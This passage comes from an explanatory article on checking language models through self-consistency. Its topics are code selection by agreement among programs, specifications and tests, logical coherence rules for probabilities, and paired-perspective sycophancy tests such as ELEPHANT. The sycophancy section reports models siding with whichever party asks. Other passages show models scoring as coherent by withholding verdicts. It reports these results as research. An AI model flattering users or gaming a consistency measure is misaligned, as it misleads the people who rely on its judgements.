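|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solution A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
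| Solution B | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Solution C | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Halves specification | – | – | 1 | 0 |
| Range specification | – | – | 1 | 1 |

Solution A behaves like one other solution, which makes a group of two, and it agrees with two specifications and one test. Its semantic prior is therefore proportional to 2 × 2 × 1 = 4. For Solution C the product is 1 × 2 × 1 = 2, if an edge of 0.5 counts as agreement. Rescaling the priors to add up to 1 within each kind of output, and minimising the loss with α = 0.95, gives these scores:

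| Output | Prior | Final score |
|---|---|---|
| Solutions A and B | 0.40 each | 0.43 each |
| Solution C | 0.20 | 0.38 |
| Halves specification | 0.33 | 0.46 |
| Range specification | 0.67 | 0.56 |
| Correct test | 0.80 | 0.51 |
| Faulty test | 0.20 | 0.34 |

The method returns Solution A or B and ranks the faulty test below the correct one, even though each test has at least one solution that passes it. CodeT would also choose A or B, with a score of 2 × 1 against 1 × 1 for C. But if the model had not written Solution B, A and C would tie under CodeT, since each passes one test. The graph would still rank A higher because of the halves specification.

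The example also shows that a specification can score high without being useful. The range specification scores higher than the halves specification because it accepts everything, including the faulty test. A specification that rules out very little agrees with almost any program.

### Where the gain came from

Huang and colleagues tested the method on GPT-3.5-Turbo, with 200 solutions, 50 specifications and 100 tests per problem. CodeT chose among the same solutions but used 500 tests per problem. The table gives the percentage of problems for which each method's first choice passed the benchmark's own tests. MBPP contains simple Python problems, and CodeContests contains problems from programming competitions. Much stronger models have since replaced GPT-3.5-Turbo, so the scores are dated, but the comparison between methods is still useful.

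| Method | HumanEval | MBPP | CodeContests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single solution | 68.38 | 66.80 | 2.57 |
| Self-consistency | 73.86 | 71.70 | 8.10 |
| CodeT | 78.05 | 71.90 | 9.92 |
| MPSC, uniform prior | 74.17 | 69.34 | 4.71 |
| MPSC, lexical prior | 82.32 | 68.38 | 5.45 |
| MPSC, semantic prior | 83.38 | 73.23 | 10.09 |
| MPSC, example tests as prior | 84.29 | – | 11.94 |

The self-consistency row is a plurality vote in which two programs count as the same answer if they pass the same generated tests and specifications.

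In the abstract of the version published in 2024, Huang and colleagues report a gain of 15.91 percentage points on HumanEval. That figure comes from the variant in the last row, which treated the example tests supplied with the problems, about two per problem, as trusted. Without this outside information, the semantic prior gained 15.00 points.

With the uniform prior, the gain on HumanEval was only 5.79 points, barely more than that of self-consistency and less than that of CodeT. On the other two benchmarks, this version did worse than self-consistency. Adding specifications and tests and linking everything that agrees therefore doesn't fully explain the result. Most of the gain on HumanEval appeared only when the prior also reflected how similar the solutions were. However, we can't credit this extra gain purely to agreement among solutions, because the semantic prior also counts the specifications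 and tests that each solution agrees with. The lexical prior, which uses only similarity of text, helped greatly on HumanEval but slightly lowered accuracy on MBPP compared with the uniform prior.

Huang and colleagues also removed one kind of output at a time. On HumanEval, accuracy with the semantic prior fell from 83.38% to 82.32% without specifications and to 78.30% without tests. On MBPP, it fell from 73.23% to 70.18% without specifications and to 72.00% without tests. On each benchmark, removing the kind of output that was more often correct lowered accuracy more. On HumanEval, 64% of the generated tests and 46% of the specifications were correct, compared with 35% and 54% on MBPP.

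Even on HumanEval, the tests and specifications were correct less often than the solutions. Agreement can still identify the correct ones. The test that MPSC ranked first on HumanEval was correct for 97% of problems. *Consistency Meets Verification* (2026) applies this in a method that discards tests that fail a check based on the one in CodeT.

Later results for CodeT suggest smaller gains on newer models. *Inference-Time Code Selection via Symbolic Equivalence Partitioning* (Cho, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested it on seven open models with up to 20 billion parameters, using ten programs per problem. On HumanEval+, which adds tests to HumanEval, average accuracy rose from 75.4% for a single program to 79.3% with CodeT. On LiveCodeBench, a set of recent competition problems, it rose from 56.5% to 61.1%.

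Cho and colleagues' own method needs no generated tests. It searches for an input on which two programs behave differently, and puts them in the same group if it finds none within a time limit. On one problem, ten programs all passed the supplied examples, but the search found that two of them returned different results for the list [0, 0, −1]. The seven programs in the largest group were all correct, and the other three were in smaller groups.

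### When all three outputs share a misreading

Running programs reliably shows whether they agree on the inputs tried, but not whether the model interpreted the task correctly. Suppose a user asks for "the middle value of a list" and wants the average of the middle two when the length is even, but the model interprets the request as asking for the lower of the two. Its solution returns 2 for [1, 2, 3, 4], its specification requires the output to be a member of the list, and its test checks that the output is 2, so all three agree. Another solution that correctly returned 2.5 would fail both the specification and the test, so the method would rank it lower.

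*Underspecification does not imply Incoherence* (Richter and Papadakis, 2026) describes an MBPP task that asks for the maximum value in a list of whole numbers, decimals and text. Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently wrote programs that returned the largest number of any kind, but the benchmark's tests required the largest whole number. Both readings are reasonable, and nothing in the model's programs indicated that the task was ambiguous.

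To see how often this happens, Richter and Papadakis drew ten programs per task from each of Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-4.1-mini and Qwen3-32B, and counted the tasks on which all ten behaved alike and were wrong. Depending on the model, the share was 10% to 16% on MBPP and 18% to 32% on LiveCodeBench. On HumanEval the lowest share was about 3%. With MBPP descriptions that were deliberately ambiguous, incomplete or contradictory, the share was 23% to 55%. Some of these failures are unavoidable, since no program can satisfy contradictory requirements, but methods that rely on disagreement to reveal a problem, such as CodeT and MPSC, cannot detect any of them from the programs alone.

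These figures do not measure how often a model's tests repeat the misreading in its programs. *Verification Trap* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested this by adding a false statement to the task description without changing what a correct program had to do. In the median task, for example, the statement might be that the list is always sorted. Solution C would pass every test that used a sorted list.

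The same model wrote 64 programs and the tests used to choose between them. The false statement made the chosen program less accurate in all 11 combinations of model and benchmark. The largest drop was on HumanEval+, where the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Coder-32B fell from 85.8% to 72.0%, even though on 84% of tasks at least one of the 64 programs was correct. The model also wrote fewer tests that could have exposed the error. Across three sizes of Qwen2.5-Coder, the share of tests with inputs that contradicted the false statement fell by 9.6 to 18.9 percentage points. A true but irrelevant statement had little effect on this share.

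He and colleagues then kept the same programs but removed the false statement from the prompt for writing tests. The method now overlooked a correct program less often, so the tests had caused part of the problem. A false statement in the prompt is a stronger cause than a model's own misreading, and the models are fairly old, but the experiment isolates the mechanism well.

Coding agents, which edit existing software over many steps, can also repeat a failure. In *Confident and Wrong*, Mehta (2026) ran GPT-5 five times on each of 50 real bugs. On 19 of them, GPT-5 submitted a fix every time and every fix failed. Mehta attributes this to repeated misreadings because the failed fixes for a bug resembled each other far more than fixes for unrelated bugs did. This is weak evidence, since fixes for the same bug will often change the same code. A more informative result is that telling GPT-5 to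 write a failing test before its fix left the success rate almost unchanged, at 44.0% instead of 44.4%, though the number of bugs on which all five fixes failed fell from 19 to 16.

### Separate prompts and outside information

A model that gets one of the three kinds of output wrong may still get another right. *Verus-SpecGym* (2026) examined 187 problems for which OpenAI's gpt5.3-codex had written a wrong formal specification. The same model solved 153 of them (82%) when asked for a Python program. On those problems, comparing the program with the specification could have shown that there was an error, but not which of the two was wrong.

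Writing the outputs in separate calls preserves more of this independence. In *On the risk of coding before testing*, Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026) collected programs with faults deliberately chosen to be hard to detect, and asked five models, including GPT-5-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, to write tests for them. Tests written from the task description alone detected about 25% of the faults, while tests written when the model was shown the faulty program detected only about 14%. Asking the model to reason step by step or to check its tests did not remove the difference. MPSC avoids this problem because its prompts for tests contain no solutions. However, even the independently written tests in the study missed about three quarters of these faults.

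Separate calls can't supply a requirement that the task description leaves out. Haeri and Ghelichi (2026), in *Specification Grounding Drives Test Effectiveness for LLM Code*, wrote short descriptions of eight programming tasks, including a median function, and left out some of the rules for unusual or invalid inputs. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 produced 30 faulty programs from these descriptions, and Sonnet 4.6 then wrote tests for them under several conditions:

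| Information given to the test writer | Faulty programs detected, out of 30 |
|---|---|
| Description only | 0 |
| Description, with instructions to plan the cases first | 2 |
| Description, with instructions to test invalid and unusual inputs | 18 |
| Description and the full rules as a paragraph | 27 |
| Description and the full rules as a list, with one test per rule | 30 |

The researchers supplied the full rules. A model that had to work out the rules from the description gained only part of the benefit. In MPSC, the model writes both the specification and the solution from the same description, so the specification can be a useful second viewpoint, but it does not supply the missing rules.

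A model's own specifications can still be effective. In another condition, Haeri and Ghelichi had the model write general properties that every output should have, like the post-conditions in MPSC, and checked them on many random inputs. This detected 28 of the 30 faulty programs without the full rules. But 2 of the 15 sets of properties also rejected a correct program. In both cases, the model had invented a requirement that a function for reading Roman numerals must reject "IIII", which the rules allowed.

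Even a few examples from outside the model can help. Cho and colleagues' method first discards programs that fail the examples supplied with a problem. Removing this step lowered accuracy by 4.4 points on HumanEval+ and 4.0 on LiveCodeBench, which would put the method roughly level with CodeT. There were also more cases in which most programs in the largest group were wrong even though the model had written at least two correct ones: 64 instead of 35 on HumanEval+, and 151 instead of 78 on LiveCodeBench.

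## Checking answers to logically linked questions

Specifications and tests are useful because software can check whether they fit a program, and logic can do a similar job for ordinary statements. Once a model has accepted a claim, logic determines how it should answer many other questions, such as whether the opposite is true. *Empowering LLMs with Logical Reasoning* (Cheng, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a question-answering model called Macaw, which answered yes to "Is a magpie a bird?" and "Does a bird have wings?" but no to "Does a magpie have wings?" Repeating each question might not have exposed the mistake. A model would contradict itself in the same way if it ruled in favour of whichever party to a dispute was asking.

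### The rules

Let p(A) be the probability that a model assigns to claim A. The table lists the most common rules, with example probabilities that break each one.

| Relation | Rule | Example that breaks it | Size of the violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| A claim and its negation | p(A) + p(not A) = 1 | 0.7 and 0.5 | 0.2, the distance of the sum from 1 |
| Implication: if A is true, so is B | p(A) ≤ p(B) | 0.6 for "this is iron", 0.5 for "this is metal" | 0.1, the excess of p(A) over p(B) |
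| Transitivity: A implies B, and B implies C | p(A) ≤ p(B) ≤ p(C) | 0.6, 0.7 and 0.4 | 0.3, the largest excess of an earlier probability over a later one |
| Mutually exclusive options, one of which must be true | The probabilities add up to 1 | 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3 | 0.2, the distance of the sum from 1 |
| Conjunction | p(A and B) is no higher than p(A) or p(B) | 0.60 and 0.70 separately, 0.66 for both | 0.06, the excess over the smaller one |
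| Conditional probability | p(A) × p(B if A) = p(A and B) | 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3, but 0.4 for both | 0.1, the difference |

The probability of a conjunction also has a lower limit. If A has a probability of 0.9 and B has 0.8, the chance that at least one is false is at most 0.1 + 0.2 = 0.3, so p(A and B) must be at least 0.7.

A model's probabilities are rarely exact, so a test needs some tolerance. *JevBench* (Feng, 2026) allows a violation of up to 0.05, which the conjunction in the table would just exceed. For yes-or-no answers, Cheng and colleagues describe a simpler measure, the share of applicable rules that the answers break. For example, the rule that iron is metal applies only if the model has answered that the material is iron.

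### A certain loss and a coherent mistake

Suppose a model gives a probability of 0.7 to a claim and 0.5 to its negation, and these are the dollar prices of two bets that each pay $1 if its statement is true. Someone who buys both bets pays $1.20. Exactly one bet will pay out, so the buyer loses $0.20 whether or not the claim is true. If the two prices added up to $0.80, the seller would lose $0.20 instead. A program that acts on every claim with a probability of at least 0.5 would also accept both the claim and its negation.

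Now suppose the model gives a probability of 0.9 to "Sydney is the capital of Australia" and 0.1 to its negation. These sum to 1, so nobody who buys or sells both bets at these prices is certain to lose, and the model passes the test even though the claim is false. It would also have passed with 0.1 and 0.9, which would have been much closer to the truth. The negation rule constrains only the sum, so it can't determine which claim should have the higher probability.

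The distance from 1 is a crude measure, because it treats 0.89 and 0.01 as no worse than 0.5 and 0.6. Both sums miss 1 by 0.1, but a model that gives 0.89 to a claim and 0.01 to its negation puts the chance that the claim is false at 11% in one answer and 1% in the other. Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, instead imagine a trader who can move the model's probabilities. The trader gains ln(p′/p) by moving the probability of what actually happens from p to p′, and loses by the same formula after moving it the wrong way. The violation is the largest profit that the trader can guarantee whatever happens. For a claim with probability p and a negation with probability q, it comes to

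V = −2 ln(√(p(1 − q)) + √((1 − p)q)).

This gives a score of 0.010 for the pair 0.5 and 0.6, 0.057 for 0.89 and 0.01, 0.043 for 0.7 and 0.5, and 0 for 0.9 and 0.1.

### Passing without an opinion

A model can avoid contradictions by never committing itself. Answering "no" to everything breaks no implication, since an implication applies only when the model accepts its first part. Random answers do fairly well too. Of the four ways to answer yes or no to A and B, only "yes, no" breaks the rule that A implies B, so coin flips satisfy it 75% of the time. Richardson, Anderson and colleagues (2026), in *From Token Probabilities to Semantic Constraints*, correct for this by measuring how much of the possible improvement over chance a model achieves:

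score = (S − S₀) / (1 − S₀)

where S is the probability that the model satisfies the rule and S₀ is the probability for random answers. A model that satisfies the implication with a probability of 0.8 scores only (0.8 − 0.75) / 0.25 = 0.2.

*Coherence Under Commitment* shows how badly a coherence score can mislead without such a correction. In this study, Mohammad and Hasan (2026) used 204 examples from FOLIO, a set of short stories each paired with a conclusion. In some examples the story proves the conclusion, in some it disproves it, and in others it settles nothing. They asked each model whether the conclusion follows from the story, and separately whether its negation follows. If the story settles nothing, the right answer to both questions is no, so the two probabilities of "yes" may add up to less than 1. Only a sum above 1 is a contradiction, and the violation is

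v = max(0, c − 1)

where c is the sum, which they call the commitment score.

Qwen2.5-3B had by far the lowest average violation of the four models in the main experiment, at 0.025. But its average commitment was only 0.115, and it gave a definite verdict on just 15 examples (7.4%). It withheld a verdict on more than 90% of the examples of every kind, including those that the story settled. The smaller Qwen2.5-1.5B had a violation of 0.166 and gave a verdict on 31% of examples. The larger model was therefore much more coherent by this measure, but its overall accuracy was slightly lower, at 38% instead of 40%. TinyLlama-1.1B gave a verdict on 79% of the examples and contradicted itself to some degree on every one. These are very small, old models, but under this formula a model of any size can lower its violation by withholding verdicts.

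Feng found the same problem on a larger scale, using 50 rules and 21 openly available models that return probabilities for a list of possible answers instead of writing text. The most coherent model scored 83.9 out of 100. A dummy model that ignored the question and spread its probability equally over the possible answers scored 89.4, although its accuracy was 39.8%, the same as guessing. Equal probabilities satisfy the rule that a claim and its negation must add up to 1, and they never break a rule that one claim must be at least as likely as another. The dummy failed only where the right probability depends on what the options mean. For example, merging two of four options should raise the probability of the merged option to 0.5, but the dummy gives each of the three resulting options one third. The three most accurate real models ranked seventh, tenth and fifteenth for coherence.

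### Stacked negations

A model that answers one version of a question correctly may still answer other versions wrongly. Gu and Chen (2026), in *Controlled Reformulation Testing for Logical Consistency in Large Language Models*, wrote 350 families of five questions, each with a basic question and four versions that change its logical form in a known way. One family starts with "Is it true that cats are mammals?" and includes a version that adds three negations to the statement, which makes the right answer no. In other families, "If it is raining, then the ground is wet" becomes its contrapositive, "If the ground is not wet, then it is not raining", which means the same thing. The models could answer yes, no or "cannot be determined".

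GPT-5.4 answered 98.9% of the basic questions correctly with its reasoning mode off, but got all five versions right in only 86.6% of families. That figure was 50% in the 50 families with nested negations, like the one about cats, and rose to 94% with reasoning on. The smaller GPT-5.4-mini also answered 98.9% of the basic questions correctly, but got every version right in only 60.3% of families. It answered both the basic question and its passive version correctly 98.7% of the time, but both the basic question and its contrapositive only 72.4% of the time, so the difficulty came mainly from the logic and not from unfamiliar wording.

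Gu and Chen call the share of fully correct families "consistency", but it measures correctness as well as coherence. A model that gave five wrong answers that fitted together would count as inconsistent. Even a small error rate per question also lowers the score considerably. If a model answered each question correctly 97% of the time, and its errors were independent, it would get all five right in 0.97⁵ ≈ 86% of families, about the same as GPT-5.4. An ordinary error rate of 3% could therefore explain the overall result. The 50% on nested negations would require an error rate of about 13% per question, which is much harder to dismiss as ordinary error because the model surely knows that cats are mammals.

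Reasoning did not always help. On questions about "all" and "some", it reduced GPT-5.4's share of fully correct families from 92% to 20%. The model answered "cannot be determined" 119 times out of 250, and was wrong every time. A test of coherence alone would have missed many of these errors if the model had given this answer to all five versions.

### Two probabilities from the same model

The size of a violation also depends on how researchers obtain the probabilities. In *Beyond Calibration*, Li, He and Li (2026) used 160 items for which exactly one of three labels is correct. In 100 of them, the task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The other 60 are medical research questions with the labels "affirmative", "negative" and "inconclusive". They asked whether each label was correct and, in a separate call, whether it was not correct,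 giving 480 pairs of questions.

Two sets of probabilities came from the same open model, Qwen3.8-27B, with its reasoning mode off. The first set contained the probabilities of "yes" and "no" as the first token of the answer. The second contained the probabilities the model wrote down when asked for them. On average, the sum of the probabilities for a claim and its negation differed from 1 by 0.293 with the first method and by 0.122 with the second.

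The errors went in opposite directions. The first-token probabilities were below 0.5 for both the claim and its negation in 196 of the 480 pairs, and above 0.5 for both in only 4. The written probabilities were above 0.5 for both in 47 pairs and below 0.5 for both in 10. So the probability that Qwen gives to a claim depends on how it is measured, and a violation found with one method may not appear with the other. The written probabilities were also coarse, with 70% of them either 0.95 or 0.05. These two values add up to 1, so a model that mostly uses them can pass the test exactly without weighing the evidence finely.

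Li and colleagues compared Qwen with Jev, a commercial model that its developer trained to return probabilities. Jev's negation violation was 0.064, about half that of Qwen's written probabilities. Repeated calls to Jev showed that random variation would account for only about 0.013 of this. But when they asked about the three labels one at a time, Jev's probabilities added up to 1.14 on average instead of 1. Jev gave slightly too much probability to each label, and this excess appears once in a negation pair but three times in a set of three labels. Satisfying one rule is therefore weak evidence that a model would satisfy another.

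### Misread negations and faulty pairs

A contradiction can mean that a model has incompatible beliefs, that it has misunderstood one of the questions, or that the questions are not related in the way the researcher thinks. The results look the same in all three cases, so researchers need further tests to tell them apart.

Feng tested different wordings of the negation, comparing mechanical ones, such as "Is it false that the answer to the following question is yes?", with natural ones. Averaged over the models, the two probabilities in a pair added up to 1 within the tolerance for 7% of the mechanical pairs and 42% of the natural ones. Both probabilities were on the same side of 0.5 in 87% of the failed mechanical pairs, as if the added words had no effect, and in 51% of the failed natural pairs. Much of the apparent incoherence therefore came from awkward wording, but most of the natural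 pairs still failed.

A negation can also avoid the word "not". If exactly one of three labels is correct, "the label is not A" means the same as "the label is B or C". When Li and colleagues used the second form, the violation in Qwen's first-token probabilities rose from 0.293 to 0.343, so a misread "not" cannot have been the main cause. They also considered whether "not a contradiction" might confuse the model as a double negative, but leaving out the labels "contradiction" and "negative" raised the violation to 0.385, which rules out that explanation too. The violation was much smaller in the written probabilities, which suggests that a good part of the problem came from using the first token to measure what the model would answer.

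Wording could explain more of Jev's negation violation. Its probabilities for "not A" and for "B or C" differed by 0.060 on average, about as much as the whole violation, so some of the violation may just be the ordinary effect of rephrasing a question.

Some pairs of statements that look like opposites can both be false. A mediocre film is neither good nor bad, so probabilities of 0.3 for "the film is good" and 0.2 for "the film is bad" would be coherent. Likewise, the forecasting questions "Will this candidate win the election?" and "Will someone else win the election?" both have the answer no if the election never takes place. Their probabilities may therefore reasonably sum to slightly less than 1, but a sum of 1.2 is still a contradiction. The two questions also need the same deadline and the same definition of winning.

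Checking the question pairs is a substantial part of the work. Paleka and colleagues had a second model call reject questions that lacked the intended relation, for example when one question's detailed conditions did not negate the other's. Feng started with 1,697 paraphrases, translations and negations written by a model. The same model then judged them and rejected 529, and a second model rejected another 345, which left fewer than half. A third model then accepted 39 of a sample of 40. However, no people checked the full set, and models that share a misunderstanding of negation could approve the same faulty pair.

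### Predicting forecasting errors

These checks suit forecasting because nobody can look up the right answer until the event has happened. Paleka and colleagues tested whether models that contradict themselves more also make worse forecasts. They collected 242 questions from the forecasting sites Metaculus and Manifold and generated others from news articles, 1,000 of which they used to measure accuracy. All the questions were about events in mid-2024, after the models' training data ended, and the outcomes were available for scoring. They used the questions to build sets of related questions for ten rules, then asked the model each question separately.

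The Brier score measures accuracy as the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better, and forecasting 0.5 every time scores 0.25. Each forecaster is a model with a particular prompt, and the table gives the correlation between forecasters' average violations and their Brier scores. A correlation of 1 would mean that Brier scores rose in a straight line with violations, and 0 would mean that the two had no linear relation.

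| Rule | Questions from forecasting sites | Questions from news articles |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional probability | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| Conjunction | 0.68 | 0.54 |
| Negation | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| Paraphrase (same probability for both wordings) | 0.57 | 0.13 |
| Implication | 0.51 | 0.21 |
| All ten rules together | 0.62 | 0.49 |

The conditional rule was a good predictor of accuracy in both sets. It requires a forecaster to give consistent probabilities for one event, for another if the first happens, and for both, which is hard without some understanding of how the events are connected. The simplest rule, negation, was an unreliable predictor. On the news questions, forecasters that violated it more were, if anything, slightly more accurate.

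These correlations compare whole forecasters, so they do not show that a contradiction on one question makes the forecast for that question less reliable. Better models may also be better at both consistency and forecasting. For comparison, Paleka and colleagues found that the models' error rates on MMLU, a general knowledge test, had correlations of 0.55 and 0.38 with the Brier score. The ten rules together did only a little better. The correlation of 0.92 for the conditional rule is the highest of many that they calculated from a small number of forecasters, so it would probably be lower with new forecasters. All the models are now old. Even o1-mini, one of the best reasoning models of the time, failed 58% of the negation tests on questions from forecasting sites, though a pair of probabilities like 0.5 and 0.6 was enough to fail.

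### Making the answers coherent

If a set of answers contains a contradiction, software can change some of them until they are consistent, but it is difficult to decide which to change. In the magpie example, logic alone can't show which of the three answers is wrong.

Early systems chose between conflicting answers with a solver, a program that searches for the combination of answers with the best total score. BeliefBank (2021), as Cheng and colleagues describe it, stores a model's answers and checks them against rules written by people. The solver flips answers that clash with the others, and the system includes related answers in later prompts. ConCoRD (2022) needs no handwritten rules, because it has the model propose several answers to each question and uses a second model to judge which of them conflict. Suppose Macaw had been 90% confident that a magpie is a bird, 80% confident that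 birds have wings and 60% confident that magpies have none. A solver would flip the last answer, because Macaw was least confident in it. But if Macaw had been most confident in its wrong answer, the solver would have changed a correct one.

A newer method, CGD-PD, uses only a claim and its negation. Huang, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Consistency-Guided Decoding for Three-Way Logical Question Answering*, designed it for tasks like FOLIO, where a conclusion can be true, false or unknown given the story. (This is not the group that developed MPSC.) If the conclusion is true, its negation must be false, and the reverse. If one is unknown, so is the other. The method works as follows:

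1. It asks the model to label the conclusion and, in a separate call, its negation. If one is true and the other false, it accepts the label for the conclusion and stops.
2. It asks again about any side that the model labelled unknown. The new prompt tells the model to keep that label only if the story lacks a necessary fact, and to name the missing fact.
3. If one side now has a definite label and the other is still unknown, it relies on the definite one. For example, if the negation is false, the conclusion must be true.
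4. If both sides are still unknown, it asks two yes-or-no questions: does the story prove the conclusion, and does it prove the negation? If exactly one answer is yes, that side wins. Otherwise the label stays unknown.
5. If both sides have definite labels that contradict each other, such as true and true, a final call chooses between the two coherent possibilities.

On the same 204 FOLIO examples, written as logical formulas so that the negation was unambiguous, the method raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 63.7% to 68.1% and Claude Sonnet 4.5's from 42.2% to 49.0%. Most of the improvement came from conclusions that the story settled but the model had labelled unknown. The share of settled conclusions that Sonnet labelled unknown fell from 73% to 53%, but the number of unsettled conclusions it labelled true or false rose from 13 to 21.

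Some of the gain may come from making more calls. CGD-PD used between four and five calls per example on average, and Huang and colleagues did not compare it with a plurality vote over the same number of calls. However, an early version with three related calls and a simpler way of combining them did not improve GPT-5.2's results on the training examples, which suggests that extra calls alone were not enough. The prompts also kept the models from reasoning before they answered, which lowered the starting accuracy and left more room for improvement. The method also misses mistakes that are logically consistent. If a model labels a true conclusion false and its negation true, step 1 accepts the answer and makes no further calls.

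An obvious way to repair incoherent probabilities is to replace them with the nearest coherent set. Paleka and colleagues built a forecaster that prompts the model with related questions and then replaces its probabilities with the ones their imaginary trader would choose. It changes 0.7 and 0.5 to about 0.6 and 0.4. The method made GPT-4o-mini's forecasts more coherent on the rules used for the repair, but did not reliably make them more coherent on other rules or more accurate.

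If the claim is true, the squared errors for the pair add up to 0.09 + 0.25 = 0.34 before the repair and 0.16 + 0.16 = 0.32 after it. If the claim is false, the total falls from 0.74 to 0.72. The repair therefore reduces the pair's total error either way, but only by 0.02. It can still worsen the forecast that matters, the one for the original claim, whose error falls from 0.49 to 0.36 if the claim is false but rises from 0.09 to 0.16 if it is true.

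DiNCo instead uses incoherence to correct a model's confidence. *Calibrating Verbalized Confidence with Self-Generated Distractors*, which introduced the method in 2025, observes that models are suggestible on unfamiliar topics and may express high confidence in almost any plausible claim. DiNCo has the model generate distractors, which are alternative answers that can't be true if its original answer is. It then asks the model about each distractor separately and uses the model's confidence in them to rescale its confidence in the original answer.

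The simplest version divides the model's confidence in each answer by its total confidence across all the answers. Suppose that a model is 80% confident that Sydney is the capital of Australia and, in separate calls, 70% confident in Melbourne and 50% in Canberra. The total is 200%, so its confidence in Sydney falls to 0.8 / 2.0 = 40%. If it had been 80% confident in Canberra and 10% in each of the others, the total would have been 100% and its confidence would have stayed the same. This method only works if the answers are incompatible with each other. If "Canberra" and "the city of Canberra" were both in the list, dividing by the total would wrongly reduce the model's confidence in a correct answer.

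The method must ask about each option in a separate call, because a model that sees all the options together can make its confidences add up to 100%. *Calibrating Verbalized Confidence with Self-Generated Distractors* reports that the coherence of separately stated confidences correlates with whether the answer is correct, and that DiNCo's confidence matches the model's accuracy better than confidence stated for all the options at once. But if a model is 90% confident in Sydney, the wrong answer, and 5% confident in each of the other two cities, the total is already 100%, so rescaling leaves its confidence in Sydney at 90%.

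## Asking about one dispute from each side

Researchers check a model's moral judgements by describing one conflict to it twice, in separate conversations, with a different party as the narrator each time, and asking whether the narrator was in the wrong. If the model says neither narrator was in the wrong, they count the two answers as inconsistent.

The test is meant to detect sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. Most tests of sycophancy need an answer key because they check whether the model agrees with a user's factual mistake. Family quarrels have no answer key, but a researcher can still compare the verdicts the model gives when asked from each side, much as they would compare two probabilities to check the negation rule.

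### How ELEPHANT builds its pairs

The best-known version of the test is part of the benchmark *ELEPHANT*. Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2026), a different group from the Cheng and colleagues who gave the magpie example, define social sycophancy as excessive protection of the user's "face", the self-image a person wants to keep up in front of others. A model can protect face by validating the user's feelings, giving vague guidance, accepting the user's framing of the situation, or taking the user's side in a moral conflict, whichever side that is. Cheng, Yu and colleagues call the last behaviour moral sycophancy and measure it with paired accounts.

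The stories come from "Am I the Asshole?", a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and readers vote on who was at fault. Cheng and colleagues sampled 2,000 posts in which readers had decided the poster was not at fault. They had GPT-4o pick out the posts in which the other person was clearly in the wrong and then rewrite each story from that person's side, which produced 1,591 pairs.

They describe the model that picked out the wrongdoers as validated. The instructions for rewriting the stories required only consistent grammar, and did not tell GPT-4o to keep every fact or to add none. One instruction could have defeated the purpose of the rewrite, because it told GPT-4o to change "Am I the asshole?" to "Is this person the asshole for doing this to me?" That question is still about the original poster, so a model that clears the same person both times is being consistent. Most of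 the published examples ask about the new narrator, so GPT-4o seems to have usually done what was intended.

In one pair, a 15-year-old asks about getting angry at a mother who went out for drinks at a sports bar without making dinner. In the rewritten version, the mother asks about going out for "a much-needed night" with her coworkers without making dinner for her child and the child's cousin. The model must answer each account with one of two labels, so there are four possible results:

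| Verdict on the teenager | Verdict on the mother | Counted as sycophantic |
|---|---|---|
| Not at fault | At fault | No |
| At fault | Not at fault | No |
| Not at fault | Not at fault | Yes |
| At fault | At fault | No |

The score is the share of pairs in which the model clears both narrators. It depends heavily on how lenient the model is in general. A model that picked labels by coin flip would score 25%. One that cleared 90% of narrators regardless of their stories would score 0.9 × 0.9 = 81%, and one that blamed every narrator would score 0%, the best possible score.

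Cheng and colleagues tested 11 models in 2025 and found that, in an average of 48% of disputes, a model told both sides they were not in the wrong. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Flash had the lowest rate, 15%, and Llama 3 8B had the highest, 68%.

### Four chatbots through two interfaces

Developers usually reach a model through an application programming interface (API), which lets their software send prompts directly. Most other people use a website or app, where the company may add instructions, safety filters or memory. Nearly all research on sycophancy has used the API. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (Klem and Peters, 2026) compares the two kinds of access.

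They took 1,000 of the ELEPHANT pairs and told each model to reply with one of the two labels and no explanation. They submitted each account once through the developer interface and three times through the consumer one, always in a new conversation. They also repeated the developer test at temperature 0 for the three models that allowed it. The table gives the percentage of pairs in which the model found neither narrator at fault.

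| Model | Developer interface, default settings | Developer interface, temperature 0 | Consumer interface |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 11.1 | 10.0 | 20.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 22.1 | 22.0 | 38.3 |
| ChatGPT-5.3 | 20.4 | – | 44.6 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 82.3 | 88.9 | 43.0 |

In the consumer interface, the rate roughly doubled for three of the models and fell by almost half for DeepSeek. Chance can't explain these differences, because all three repetitions in the consumer interface gave the same result for 91.4% of pairs, and DeepSeek's rate stayed between 42.5% and 43.3%. The models' answers were therefore highly repeatable, even when they cleared both sides.

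DeepSeek's 82.3% means that it judged at least 82.3% of the rewritten narrators not at fault, though Cheng and colleagues had selected these narrators because they seemed clearly in the wrong. A model that strongly preferred the label "not at fault", whoever was asking, would produce the same result. Klem and Peters suggest that a Chinese emphasis on social harmony might explain the lower rate in DeepSeek's consumer interface, but the same company runs the developer interface, where the rate was by far the highest. They acknowledge that their study cannot identify which feature of the interfaces caused the differences.

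They also collected free-text responses to 1,000 posts whose authors the forum had blamed, and used GPT-4o to check them for the other three kinds of social sycophancy. Vague responses were more common in all four consumer interfaces than in the developer ones, and Claude's rate rose from 33% to 64%. ChatGPT accepted the user's framing in 93% of responses in the consumer interface and 63% in the developer one, while Gemini accepted it slightly less often in the consumer interface. These results are less reliable than the paired verdicts because GPT-4o had to interpret each response. In a sample of responses on which two people agreed, they labeled 30% as accepting the user's framing, while GPT-4o labeled 52% that way.

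### Must one of them be at fault?

Clearing both narrators is a contradiction only if at least one of them did something wrong. In the dinner dispute, the teenager asks about getting angry, while the mother asks about going out. It can be reasonable for a parent to take an evening off and for a hungry 15-year-old to be annoyed about it. Someone who thinks neither did anything wrong has to answer "not at fault" twice, which the benchmark would count as sycophancy.

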